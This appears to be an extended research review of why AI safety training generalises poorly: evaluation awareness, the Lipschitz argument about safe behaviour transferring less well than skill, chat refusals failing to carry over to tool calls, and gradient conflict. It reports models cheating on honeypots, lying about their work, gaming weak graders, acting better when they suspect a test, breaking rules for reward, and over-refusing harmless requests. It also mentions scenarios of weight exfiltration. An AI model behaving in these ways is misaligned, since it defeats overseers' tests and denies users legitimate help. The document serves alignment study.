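All of these methods still rely on the model to extend its principles to decisions far more serious than those in its training. Herd (2026) argues in *Broadening the training set for alignment* that developers should include some of those decisions in the training data. Herd uses the example of training a network to recognise forks to explain why "out-of-distribution" is too imprecise a term.

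Suppose a network was trained on forks with three, four and five tines. A new fork of similar design differs only slightly from those examples. A six-tined fork differs in only one important respect, but the network may well get it wrong. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table differs in almost every way. Herd puts the step from training a chatbot to trusting it to run the world roughly in this last group.

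Developers can broaden training data in two ways. They can add new kinds of decision. Herd's examples include a user who asks the model to help copy its weights out of the company's control, arguing that this would avert a disaster, and a model that realises it could steer the people around it towards a world that nearly everyone would prefer. Developers can also vary details that should make no difference, such as the setting, the length of the prompt and how much the model reasons first. Varying the colours and textures of simulated rooms, for example, has helped networks that learned to fly in simulation to fly in real rooms.

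Kutasov's experiments are relevant to both parts of this proposal. Adding unused tools changed only the setting and helped a little. Training on near-copies of the honeypots added the dangerous decision, but it helped less on the broader audit than training on advice about other people's dilemmas. Including a decision is evidently not enough, and Herd's scenarios would probably also need good explanations in the responses and much more variety than the near-copies had.

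Herd also warns that such training could backfire. A developer might train a system to reason brilliantly and pursue power, then at the end train it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant that would never seek power. Because it reasons well, the system might later examine its own behaviour and decide that this conclusion was false. Real training is less extreme, but it also combines several aims, such as solving hard problems, following instructions and keeping users engaged. Herd worries that teaching a model conclusions about its goals may amount to lying to it if the rest of its training gives it different goals.

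This is a reason to prefer documents stating that Anthropic wants Claude to have a trait over documents stating that Claude has it. Kutasov and colleagues tried both. The first statement stays true even if the model later detects that it behaves differently, while the second may not. The gap between models' answers about what Claude believes and their answers about what they themselves believe is consistent with Herd's concern, though it could also just mean that the training was incomplete.

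### Did the models learn to recognise tests?

These results could also mean that the training changed only how Sonnet 4 interpreted the honeypots. Before the training, it may have read them as dramatic fiction. Afterwards, it may have taken them for ethics tests and behaved well for that reason. A bank's payment system resembles neither, so the model's behaviour there might not have changed at all.

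Some models behave better when they suspect a test. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Anthropic looked for internal features of Sonnet 4.5 that had become more active during alignment training. Several related to fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed one of these, the model mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the honeypots, so some of its good results probably depended on noticing that a scenario was artificial.

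Teaching principles does not rule out the same problem. OpenAI and Apollo's training against covert actions also used written principles, and it made the models' reasoning more likely to include remarks that they were probably being tested. The Decoder reported that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks and less common when they added them.

In the OpenAI paper *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its score substantially, and giving it a false purpose lowered its score. The models with the largest gaps between tests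 and real use also guessed the purpose wrongly most often.

If this holds for honeypots, the results depend on whether a model knows what the test checks for. Training on near-copies of a honeypot teaches a model this, which would explain why it improved scores on the honeypots but did so little to improve scores on the broader audits. The advice data contained no AI in danger of being wiped and no incriminating emails, so a model could not have learned from it what a honeypot looks like.

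The model could have learned to recognise when a situation involves an ethical choice. That would raise its score on a honeypot, but it would also help in real use, where a model has to recognise an improper transfer. The ablation is also evidence against the idea that the model merely learned to spot tests. Removing the final rewrite of the answers eliminated almost all of the benefit, even though the users' dilemmas stayed the same. If seeing dilemmas had been enough to teach the model to recognise a test, the weaker answers should have worked nearly as well.

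Good results on the broader audit are less reassuring than they may seem, because a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's figures on how often a model's internal activity suggested that it treated an audit as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figures were 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

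*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post (peralice, 2026), gives a rough estimate for a newer model, using a programming honeypot that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt opened with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same statement made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The statement also contained a hint about what the benchmark measured, so the result does not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's.

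peralice also found that Fable 5.2 hardly cheated at all in most of the other honeypots, yet still lied about its work and exploited weak grading about as often as Claude Opus 5.5. This was a few days' work and its author calls it tentative. But it is the pattern one would expect if a model had become better at recognising honeypots without becoming much more honest.

Kutasov's main experiments used older and less capable models, which may have been worse at recognising tests. In the sample of its reasoning, the advice-trained model treats the scenario as real, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Suppressing test-related features in both the advice-trained model and the one trained on near-copies would be more informative than reading their reasoning. If the advice-trained model kept most of its improvement and the other model lost its own, the case for teaching reasons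 would be much stronger.

Developers can also look beyond artificial tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment and adversarial auditing alongside fixed evaluations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes removing identifying details from real conversations and replaying them with the new model. These prompts contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. But real users seldom present a model with both a threat to its existence and the means to blackmail someone, so replayed conversations provide little evidence of how it would behave in that situation.

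## Why safe behaviour can transfer less well than skill

The training methods described so far are meant to improve transfer by fixing faults in the data, with better examples or better explanations. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that part of the difficulty comes from safety itself, because the safe way to do a task depends on the task's details in a more complicated way than just doing the task does. An agent could then learn from its training tasks how to do new tasks, but not how to do them safely.

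*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that training agents with reinforcement learning in several environments substantially improved their skill in new ones. The study measured only skill, so it does not show whether safe behaviour would also have carried over.

Safe behaviour may transfer less well than skill because a small change in the task can change which action is safe. Suppose a drone has to fly to one of two landing spots a metre apart. If nothing is in the way, the two flights are almost identical. But if a no-fly zone lies between the drone and the spots, the safe route to one may go left around the zone and the safe route to the other may go right. Similarly, a bank's model might get two requests to transfer money that differ only in that one approval has expired. A model that ignores safety makes the same tool call both times, while a safe model must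 make it only if the approval is still valid.

### Measuring how sharply the right action changes

The Lipschitz constant, L, measures this sharpness. It is the largest ratio of the change in output to the change in input, across all pairs of inputs. On a hillside, where the input is your position and the output is your height, L is the steepest slope.

Here the input is the description of a task and the output is the right way to act. Suppose a learner acts perfectly on all its training tasks, and the nearest one is a distance δ from the new task. The right behaviour on the new task can then differ from the right behaviour on that nearest task by up to L × δ. If L doubles, the training tasks must be twice as close together to give the same guarantee. When k numbers describe a task, that takes about 2^k times as many training tasks, or roughly 1,000 times as many for k = 10. This is a worst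 case, and a learner that finds the right pattern may need far fewer.

### The control problem

Slutzky and colleagues proved their result for a standard problem in control theory. The state x is a list of numbers, such as how far the temperature in each room of a building is from its target. At each step the agent chooses an action u, such as how much to heat or cool each room. The next state is

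A·x + B·u + D·w.

The matrix A determines how much of each deviation remains, B determines how much effect the actions have, and D·w is a disturbance, such as a draught. Each task is defined by a matrix Q that sets the penalty for deviations, so a new task might make one room matter more and another less. A matrix R sets the penalty for acting and is the same for every task. In both versions of the problem, the agent multiplies the state by a matrix K to get its action, and the best K depends on Q.

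The "unsafe" controller, K_unsafe(Q), minimises the average cost under random disturbances. The safe controller, K_safe(Q), minimises the cost under the worst possible disturbances of a limited total size. Safety here means coping with problems when they occur, which the researchers call risk handling. The theorem does not cover risk avoidance, their term for staying out of forbidden situations.

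With a single room, both controllers follow from a short calculation. Suppose that a fifth of any deviation remains after an hour without heating. The controller corrects a further share k, which leaves c = 0.2 − k. Let q be the cost of a deviation, and let the cost of acting be 1. Random draughts partly cancel out, and the average cost is proportional to

(q + k²) / (1 − c²).

The worst draught keeps blowing the same way, so the deviations pile up, and the cost is proportional to

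(q + k²) / (1 − c)².

Minimising each expression gives the best correction:

| Cost of a deviation (q) | Best k, random draughts | Best k, worst draught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| 0.10 | 0.019 | 0.125 |
| 0.15 | 0.027 | 0.188 |

When comfort matters more, the ordinary controller hardly changes, because most of each deviation disappears anyway. The safe controller changes a lot, with a Lipschitz constant of 1.25, about six times the ordinary controller's 0.21.

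### What the theorem guarantees

For systems with many dimensions, Slutzky and colleagues proved that

L_safe ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × L_unsafe.

‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch any state in one step, and ‖B‖ is the same for B. ‖R⁻¹‖ is large when some action carries a small penalty. The alignment factor α is at most 1, and it reaches 1 when deviations last longest in the direction where actions have the strongest effect and the smallest penalty. The fraction in front of L_unsafe grows without limit as ‖A‖ shrinks, so the safe controller can be sharper than the unsafe one by any factor.

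The fraction can also be less than 1, and then the theorem does not show that the safe controller is sharper at all. If ‖B‖, ‖R⁻¹‖ and α are all 1, the fraction is

1 / (6‖A‖),

which exceeds 1 only when ‖A‖ is below about 0.167. The theorem also requires deviations to die out quickly, and with these values that means ‖A‖ must be below about 0.26. Between 0.167 and 0.26 the theorem applies but does not settle which controller is sharper.

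The single room falls in this gap. Its ‖A‖ is 0.2, so the theorem guarantees a ratio of only 0.83, while the true ratio is 6. The safe controller really is much sharper, and the guarantee is weak because of the method of proof. The last step of the proof drops a factor of 1/(1 − ‖A‖). Keeping it would easily remove part of the slack, raising the cut-off from 0.167 to about 0.21.

The proof also assumes conditions that real systems rarely meet exactly, such as that A, B and D are symmetric and commute. Slutzky and colleagues therefore also estimated the two Lipschitz constants numerically for 90 random systems that were not required to meet these conditions, with ‖A‖ as high as 0.7. The safe controller consistently had the larger Lipschitz constant.

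A steeper function is not always harder to learn. In the single room, the safe correction is exactly 1.25 × q until q reaches 0.16. This is a straight line, so a learner that expected a line could work it out from two training tasks. The ordinary controller is flatter but slightly curved. Multiplying every output by six makes a function six times as steep without changing its shape. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they use the Lipschitz constant as a stand-in for difficulty and rely on earlier theory to link the two. Their experiments are therefore the main evidence on whether safe behaviour is harder to transfer in practice.

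### Students that copy a safe or an unsafe teacher

In each experiment, a student network learned to copy either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The researchers compared how closely the student matched its teacher on training tasks and on new ones.

In the quadcopter experiment, each task was to fly a simulated four-rotor drone to a different target. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another coped with gusts with a force of up to a fifth of the drone's weight. Students learned from 30 targets and were tested on 10 new ones.

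In the third setting, a one-billion-parameter Llama model learned to fill in customer records through a web browser by copying GPT-5.2. Each task was a type of job, such as creating an account from a name, phone number and state. The safe teacher's instructions contained seven rules, such as warning the user before entering a phone number that does not have ten digits. There were 24 training tasks and 6 new ones.

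| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
| Linear control | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (avoids cubes) | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (copes with gusts) | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Language model agent | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Language model agent | Unsafe | 15.77 | 16.93 |

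For linear control and the quadcopter, the score is the squared error divided by the teacher's squared action, times 10,000. A score of 100 means the student's error is about 10% of the size of the teacher's action. On new targets, the quadcopter student was off by about 12% when it copied the teacher that avoids cubes and by 5% when it copied the unsafe one. For the language model, the score is the percentage of actions that did not exactly match the teacher's.

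In all three settings, students copied both kinds of teacher about equally well on familiar tasks, but did much worse on new tasks if their teacher was safe. A developer who tested only familiar tasks would not have seen this difference.

Training on many more tasks did not remove the difference in linear control. The version of the experiment above gave the student examples of actions from 800 tasks. Another version gave it the exact controller for each of 64,000 training tasks, but its error on new tasks was still 1,265.53 for the safe controller, compared with 14.16 for the unsafe one. This is likely because the worst disturbance acts in whichever direction is weakest, and a small change in the task can change which direction that is.

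### How far these results reach

The language model result matters most for safety training and is also the hardest to interpret. Slutzky and colleagues had programs that could check whether an agent broke any of the seven rules, but their comparison counts how often the student exactly matched the teacher. Much of what the safe teacher did beyond the job itself was send warnings in its own words, so a student that gave the right warning in different words would count as wrong.

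The safe teacher took 2,673 actions to do the same jobs that the unsafe teacher did in 2,349. The extra actions make up about 12% of the safe teacher's total, and the gap between the two students on new tasks was 9 points, so trouble with the warnings alone could explain the whole gap. The student may have left the warnings out, which would be a real safety failure, or phrased them differently. Wording was evidently not much of a problem on familiar tasks, but a warning in a new task may have to mention a kind of record that the student has never written about.

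Dividing the error by the size of the teacher's action causes a similar problem in the other two settings. It keeps teachers with larger actions from seeming harder to copy, but it exaggerates small mistakes when the teacher's action is small. If safe and unsafe teachers make small corrections at different times, their scores are not fully comparable. This effect is probably too small to explain the gaps in linear control.

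The student also never saw the seven rules and had to infer them from what the teacher did. It might see a warning about a nine-digit phone number without learning that the number of digits was the reason. Companies that deploy an agent would normally put such rules in its instructions. A larger model might also infer the rules better than one with a billion parameters. All the students learned only by imitation.

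Training a student on arbitrary rules would show whether the difficulty has anything to do with safety. The software benchmark that the researchers adapted came with such rules, such as filling in the job title before the first name, but they replaced them because breaking them would harm nobody. If following arbitrary rules transferred just as badly, the cause would be that the agent had extra conditions to follow, whatever their purpose.

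### From refusing in words to withholding a tool call

Moving from chat to tools is the kind of large jump that Slutzky's argument concerns. The safe answer to a harmful request in chat is a sentence, but with tools it may be to make no call, make a different call or ask for a missing approval. Kutasov and colleagues traced Claude 4's misbehaviour mainly to this gap between chat and tool use. They reduced such misbehaviour by adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the safety training, even though the model never needed the tools.

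Gupta and colleagues studied the internal activations of their five open-weight models to find out why refusals in chat did not carry over. For each model, they averaged the activations over harmful chat prompts and over harmless ones, and used the difference as a "refusal direction". In four of the five models, activity along this direction was lower when tools were available. When an unsafe run and a safe run were picked at random, the unsafe one had the lower activity 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

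A weakened refusal signal does not seem to be the whole problem, because restoring it did not make the models safe. When the researchers set the signal back to its level in chat, this prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, and less than half in most models. When it did prevent an unsafe call, the model usually made no call at all instead of a safer one. Strengthening the signal further nearly eliminated unsafe calls, but only at strengths that also stopped harmless tool use or garbled the output.

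A stronger tendency to refuse is therefore a poor substitute for knowing which calls to make. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested this with versions of the same workflow, separately varying how risky an action looked and whether the agent had permission to take it. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. A bank using such a model would have few improper transfers, but the model would also fail to make most legitimate transfers that looked suspicious.

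Reminding a model of the rules helps some models much more than others. In Gupta's tests, an explicit safety reminder in the system prompt reduced how often a request refused in chat led to an unsafe call from 25% to 3% in Gemma-3-27B, but only from 25% to 23% in Mistral-7B. Cartagena and Teixeira found that models attempted forbidden calls as often when the software blocked them as when it let them through.

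### Training a model to follow rules that change

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) reports a case in which safe behaviour did carry over to new kinds of task. Shen used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on tasks where breaking a stated rule earns more reward. In one type of task, the model has to finish computing jobs and may send only a limited number of requests to an outside service. Requests beyond the limit still go through, and they let the model finish more work and earn more reward. The model can always complete the task within the limit, but it has to exceed the limit to earn the highest reward.

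One version of the model trained on the task reward alone. Another trained on the same reward, with 1 subtracted from any run that broke a rule, even if the model later corrected the violation. Obeying the rule is the best strategy if the penalty is larger than the extra reward from breaking the rule. For example, if the best run that obeys the rule earns 0.70 and the best run that breaks it earns 0.95, the penalty lowers the second figure to −0.05.

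The penalty worked on new tasks of the same type. With a tight limit on requests, the model trained with the penalty finished 91.7% of runs without breaking a rule, compared with 72.9% before training and 25.0% after training on reward alone. When the instructions raised the limit, it used the extra requests, so it had not simply learned to do less. It then did almost as much work as the model trained on reward alone, scoring 0.965 against 0.999, compared with 0.834 before training.

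Shen then tested the same models on a different kind of work, in which they had to process data and publish the result with a valid test report and approval. After the report passed, the owner changed the rule for testing, and a later review changed the terms of the approval. The result was still correct, but the report and approval were out of date. In one example, the model trained on reward alone published with the old approval, while the model trained with the penalty renewed both documents first.

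The table gives the share of runs that finished the task without breaking a rule. None of these tasks was in the training data.

| New task | Before training | Reward only | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing report and approval rules | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| The same, with changing permission to use a vendor | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |
| Changing rules, in financial settlement | 56.3% | 33.3% | 83.3% |
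| Changing rules, in public services | 27.1% | 33.3% | 45.8% |

On the 32 tasks in the top row, training on reward alone made the model 14 points worse than it was at the start. Adding the penalty made it 22 points better than at the start, a difference of 36 points between the two methods. The gains were smaller when the model also had to keep track of vendor permissions. In public services, the model trained with the penalty still broke a rule or failed to finish in more than half of the runs.

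Transfer was weaker from a different training task. Shen trained another pair of models only on repairing software and tested them on dividing up a limited budget. On 31 new tasks, the model trained on reward alone broke a rule and earned more than any permitted strategy could in 45.2% of runs. The rate was 27.4% for the model trained with the penalty, and 32.3% before training. When unprofitable violations are also counted, the model trained with the penalty broke a rule in 39 of 62 runs, the same number as before training. On this task, the penalty mostly prevented harm that training on reward alone would have caused.

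### Shortcuts spread too

Shen's experiments also show how easily models learn to break rules. In one training run, limiting the tasks that let the model profit by breaking a rule to a quarter of the total delayed the problem but did not prevent it. Early in training, this model broke the request limit for profit in 18.8% of runs on new tasks, compared with 81.3% for a model that could profit from a violation in every training task. After 128 updates, the first model's rate had risen to 97.9%.

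Some of this behaviour also appeared outside Shen's own tasks. On a benchmark of machine learning problems, a model trained on reward alone used the test answers as inputs for its predictions. Shen gives examples but no overall rate, so we don't know how often this happened.

The penalty was much less effective once a model had learned the shortcuts. Shen continued training a model that had first been trained on reward alone. After further training on reward alone, it broke a rule in 44 of 48 runs of the request task. After further training with the penalty instead, it still broke a rule in 34 of 48. A model trained with the penalty from the beginning broke a rule in only 4 of 48 runs on a similar set of tasks. Developers would do better to include such a penalty from the start than to add one after a problem appears.

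Each of these comparisons uses only one trained model of each kind, so another training run might give somewhat different numbers. The models are also small, with four billion parameters. The improvement on changing report and approval rules appeared in all four business settings Shen tried, but Shen tested the same trained models in each.

### What the successes have in common

The clearest difference between Shen's model and Slutzky's student is that Shen's model was given the rules in its instructions, in both training and testing. A model can then learn to check the current rule before each step and apply that habit to rules it has never seen. The right action still changes abruptly when an approval expires, but the prompt contains the reason for the change. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations of tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relationship between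 them. Writing the requirement into the task description may be the most basic way to do that.

Besides rules it can read, a model also seems to need training in which following those rules affects its reward. Shen's models trained on reward alone could read the same rules, but they learned to break them. Gupta's reminders barely affected one of the models.

Practising the same kind of action in training probably helps too. Shen's model used tools in both training and testing, whereas models with chat-only safety training had never practised withholding a tool call. But such practice can't be essential, because Anthropic's training on advice to users contained only chat and still improved conduct with tools. That data explained which norm an action would break, and Shen's penalty depended on whether an action had broken one, so both models could learn what makes an action wrong. A student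 that copies clicks, or a chatbot that learns to produce refusals, can do well in training without learning this.

This explanation fits the results, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Shen counted violations and Slutzky counted inexact copies, so their measures might give different results for the same agent. The formal measures of relatedness don't show whether the explanation is right either, since nobody has calculated them for these tasks.

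Two fairly cheap experiments could help test whether safe behaviour carries over only when the model can read the rules. Researchers could put the seven rules in the prompt of Slutzky's student and count violations instead of inexact matches. They could also repeat Shen's training with the same penalty but leave the rules out of the instructions. If the model did need to read the rules, the bank would be in a fairly good position, because it can write its approval procedure into the system prompt. But its model would still be unreliable wherever good conduct depends on a rule nobody thought to write down.

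## When tasks compete: limited capacity, conflicting updates and negative transfer

The bank's model has to stop improper transfers, complete proper ones, answer customers and sometimes write scripts, all with one set of parameters. Training that improves one of these abilities can make another worse. The shared part of the model may be too small to serve every task, or the updates for different tasks may push the same parameters in opposite directions. A larger model should help if capacity is the problem, but conflicting updates need to be combined in a different way.

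### A shared part that is too large or too small

In *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) analysed networks with a shared representation and a separate head for each task. They measured capacity as the number of features the shared part can output. In their simplest case, the right answer for each task is a weighted sum of the inputs, so each task needs only one feature, its own weighted sum.

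With ten such tasks and ten features, the shared part can give every task a feature of its own. Each task then gets the same solution as if it were trained alone, so none benefits from another's data. Sharing could have helped a task with few examples, because a model trained on that task alone will partly fit the noise in them. With fewer than ten features, the tasks have to share, which can help or hurt.

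Suppose two tasks must share one feature. Each task's weights give its ideal direction, but training settles on a single compromise. The table applies their equations to a case where inputs vary equally in every direction and the labels contain no noise. It shows how much of the variation in each task's answers the compromise can explain.

| Angle between ideal directions | Each task, with equal data | Task A, with ten times the data | Task B |
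|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 99% | over 99% | 97% |
| 30° | 93% | over 99% | 78% |
| 60° | 75% | over 99% | 29% |

With equal data, both tasks lose the same amount. If A has ten times the data, the compromise lies almost exactly in A's direction and nearly all the loss falls on B. This loss would hardly show in an average over all the examples. Training with A may still be better for B if B's own examples are few and noisy, since training on B alone could easily miss its ideal direction by more than 30°. Under the multitask no-free-lunch theorem, pooling can also do harm even when the tasks agree.

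Transfer also depends on how the tasks' inputs vary. In one of their simulations, the ideal directions for the source and target tasks were only about 16° apart. The source helped when the inputs of both tasks varied in the same way. When the source's inputs varied mainly in other directions, a small amount of source data made performance on the target worse, but a large amount improved it. A few such examples contain little information about the weights the target depends on. A developer who drops a source because a small sample hurt performance could therefore be giving up data that would help in larger amounts.

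Wu and colleagues also trained one small network on six text classification tasks, most of them about opinions in reviews. It did best with a capacity of 100, while the best separate models had a combined capacity of 1,205. The shared network averaged 85.1% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the separate models. Despite the higher average, there was negative transfer on the task least like the others, sorting questions by type, where accuracy fell from 85.7% to 78.7%.

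The best-known case of competition for capacity in language models comes from multilingual training without translated text. In 2020 Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook described a "curse of multilinguality". In a model of fixed size, adding languages at first improved results for languages with little text, but beyond some point it made the model worse overall. Using a larger model recovered part of the loss.

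### Do large models still run short of room?

Wu and colleagues note that their result concerns much smaller capacities than the theory of over-parametrised networks, which have far more parameters than they need to fit their data. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters presumably has enough capacity for a rule about wire transfers. Recent evidence on whether size still limits safety training is suggestive at best.

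The largest comparison comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In early tests, the company applied the same safety data and training recipe to models with 100 billion and 501 billion parameters. The larger model's rate of refusing harmless requests was 48.7% lower in relative terms, while its pass rate on harmful requests was 3.1% lower. Part of this may be a greater willingness to answer anything, but that alone would probably have lowered the pass rate on harmful requests more. The larger model seems to have been better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which could be due to greater general ability as easily as to spare capacity.

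Safety training can improve a model on one task and make it worse on another, and small model size evidently isn't the only cause. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 models of three sizes the same safety fine-tuning. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, became much better at handling harmful requests, but its score on a test of stereotypes fell from 94 to 79. The models with 3 and 7 billion parameters scored 100 on that test afterwards, which suggests that the smallest model lacked capacity. However, the score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters also fell, from 90 to 70, after a different kind of safety training, direct preference optimisation.

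Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for competition inside the network. They trained 54 small reward models, the graders used in reinforcement learning, on human choices between pairs of responses. Each model learned from choices about helpfulness, choices about harmlessness, or both. For each goal, the researchers identified the 10% of neurons with the highest activations, and nearly half of these neurons were the same for both goals. Copying the shared neurons' activations into a model trained on both goals shifted its behaviour in opposite directions, depending on whether they came from a helpful-only or a harmless-only model.

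The copying experiment is fairly good evidence that the two goals compete for the same neurons. The overlap alone is weaker evidence, because a neuron that is highly active on all text would appear on both lists. The models are from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, which are tiny by current standards, so the result provides little evidence about Beam.

A larger model also can't make up for missing training examples. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained safety classifiers on some kinds of failure and found that they often missed other kinds. Adding a detector for unfamiliar conversations helped catch more of these failures than making the classifier 20 times larger.

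### When one update undoes another

Each training step changes the model's parameters slightly. Here, a task's gradient means the direction of change that would improve performance on the task fastest, though papers usually define it with the opposite sign, as the direction that increases the error. The effect of a small update on a task is roughly the dot product of the update and the task's gradient, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.

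In a model with two parameters, the safety gradient might be (1, 0) and the helpfulness gradient (−3, 1). Their dot product is −3, and a negative value means the tasks conflict. Ordinary training adds the gradients, giving (−2, 1). This changes safety by −2 and helpfulness by +7, so the step makes the model less safe even though it includes the safety gradient.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a method called PCGrad that removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. To remove from g₁ the part that opposes g₂, it computes

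g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) × g₂.

For the safety gradient this is

(1, 0) − (−3/10) × (−3, 1) = (0.1, 0.3),

and for the helpfulness gradient it is

(−3, 1) − (−3/1) × (1, 0) = (0, 1).

The sum is (0.1, 1.3), which changes safety by +0.1 and helpfulness by +1. Both tasks now improve, though helpfulness improves much less than before. PCGrad changes gradients only when they conflict.

Yu and colleagues attribute the harm to a combination of three conditions: the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and the error surface curves sharply. They do not regard conflict alone as harmful, and in this example the plain sum still improves the total by 5. When all three conditions hold, a step helps the dominant task less than its gradient suggests and harms the other task more. PCGrad helped considerably in such cases, and it improved results on multitask reinforcement learning problems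 by more than 30 percentage points.

PCGrad cannot help when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. For example, projecting (1, 0) and (−3, 0) off each other reduces both to zero, and training stops. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, and that with several tasks the results depend on making the projections in random order. The paper suggests that, because the order matters, removing the conflicting part may not always be right.

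### What projection has achieved in safety training

Recent safety methods use the same projection but differ in which task they protect. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data, some of which may be harmful. Their method, SafeGrad, projects only the customer's gradient and always applies the safety gradient in full. Sun and colleagues instead protect the model's general abilities during safety training. They estimate the gradients of those abilities from a few hundred ordinary examples, then remove any component of the safety gradient that lies along them.

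| Rule, applied to the example | Update | Effect on safety | Effect on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gradients | (−2, 1) | −2 | +7 |
| Project both (PCGrad) | (0.1, 1.3) | +0.1 | +1 |
| Project helpfulness only, then add | (1, 1) | +1 | −2 |
| Project safety only, and apply it alone | (0.1, 0.3) | +0.1 | 0 |

The third rule prioritizes safety and can make the other task worse. That is acceptable if the other gradient comes partly from harmful data, but less so if it comes from honest customers' data. The fourth rule protects abilities but leaves only a small safety gain. Unlike PCGrad, it also removes parts of the safety gradient that would have improved those abilities.

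SafeGrad did well in the situation it was designed for. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples of sentiment classification, with up to a quarter of them replaced by harmful examples. When a quarter were replaced, the model gave unsafe answers to 53.8% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning. Mixing in 100 safety examples reduced this to 37.5%, and SafeGrad reduced it to 4.2% with the same 100 examples. Sentiment accuracy was about 94% in all three cases.

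It is unclear how much of this the projection achieved. The cosine between the two gradients, which is −1 for exact opposites and 0 for unrelated directions, averaged −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful. At that value, the projection removes a component only 5% as long as the customer's gradient. SafeGrad also replaced the usual safety objective with one that keeps the model's word probabilities on the safety prompts close to those of the original model. That change could plausibly account for much of the benefit, although the gradients may have conflicted more strongly in some steps, where the projection would have removed more.

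With purely harmless data the cosine was 0.02, so there was hardly any conflict to remove. *NeuronGuard* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it reports a negative dot product in a large fraction of steps and corrects one of the two gradients at random each time. But the gradients of two unrelated tasks would have a negative dot product about half the time by chance, so counting such steps can't show that the tasks conflict.

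Sun and colleagues report that their projection method raised the "average gain" of safety training from 34.0% to 42.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. This is the average percentage change from the original model across ten benchmarks, so benchmarks with very low starting scores dominate it. In Llama, one test of short factual questions, SimpleQA, accounts for the entire improvement. The original model answered 1.90% of the questions correctly. Ordinary safety training lowered this to 0.28%, which counts as a change of −85%, while training with projection raised it to 3.28%, which counts as +73%. Across the other nine benchmarks, the average gain fell slightly, from about 31% to 29%. The individual scores are more informative than the average, and Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at them.

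| Llama-3.1-8B, higher is better | Before | Ordinary safety training | General data mixed in | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (StrongReject) | 56.6 | 99.9 | 75.7 | 94.5 |
| Safety on WildChat prompts | 15.8 | 59.4 | 17.6 | 45.8 |
| Stereotypes | 89.9 | 72.6 | 94.4 | 88.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 59.2 | 57.7 |
| Robustness to altered text (AdvGLUE) | 46.3 | 34.5 | 44.7 | 43.7 |

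Ordinary safety training lowered the model's instruction-following score by about a third, and projection recovered more than half of that loss. Projection made the model somewhat less safe than ordinary training did on two tests, but nearly matched it on stereotypes. Mixing 10,000 general examples into the training preserved abilities about as well as projection did, but lost almost all of the improvement on WildChat. Projection was therefore a better compromise here than simply adding data.

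*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a method that lets developers set the weight of each goal. It reports better trade-offs than earlier methods in both summarisation and safety training, across several model families. All of these methods can only prevent damage to tasks whose gradients the developer computes, so projection offers no direct protection to a task that nobody thought of.

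### Refusals that spread and safety that fades

A model that learns to refuse harmful requests often starts refusing harmless ones that resemble them. Tanwar and Atanasova measured an extreme case, in which harmless-only reward models preferred a refusal to an answer 98.7% of the time when a request was truly harmful. The models preferred the answer just 5.8% of the time when a request only sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. A chatbot trained with these reward models would learn to refuse nearly all requests of both kinds.

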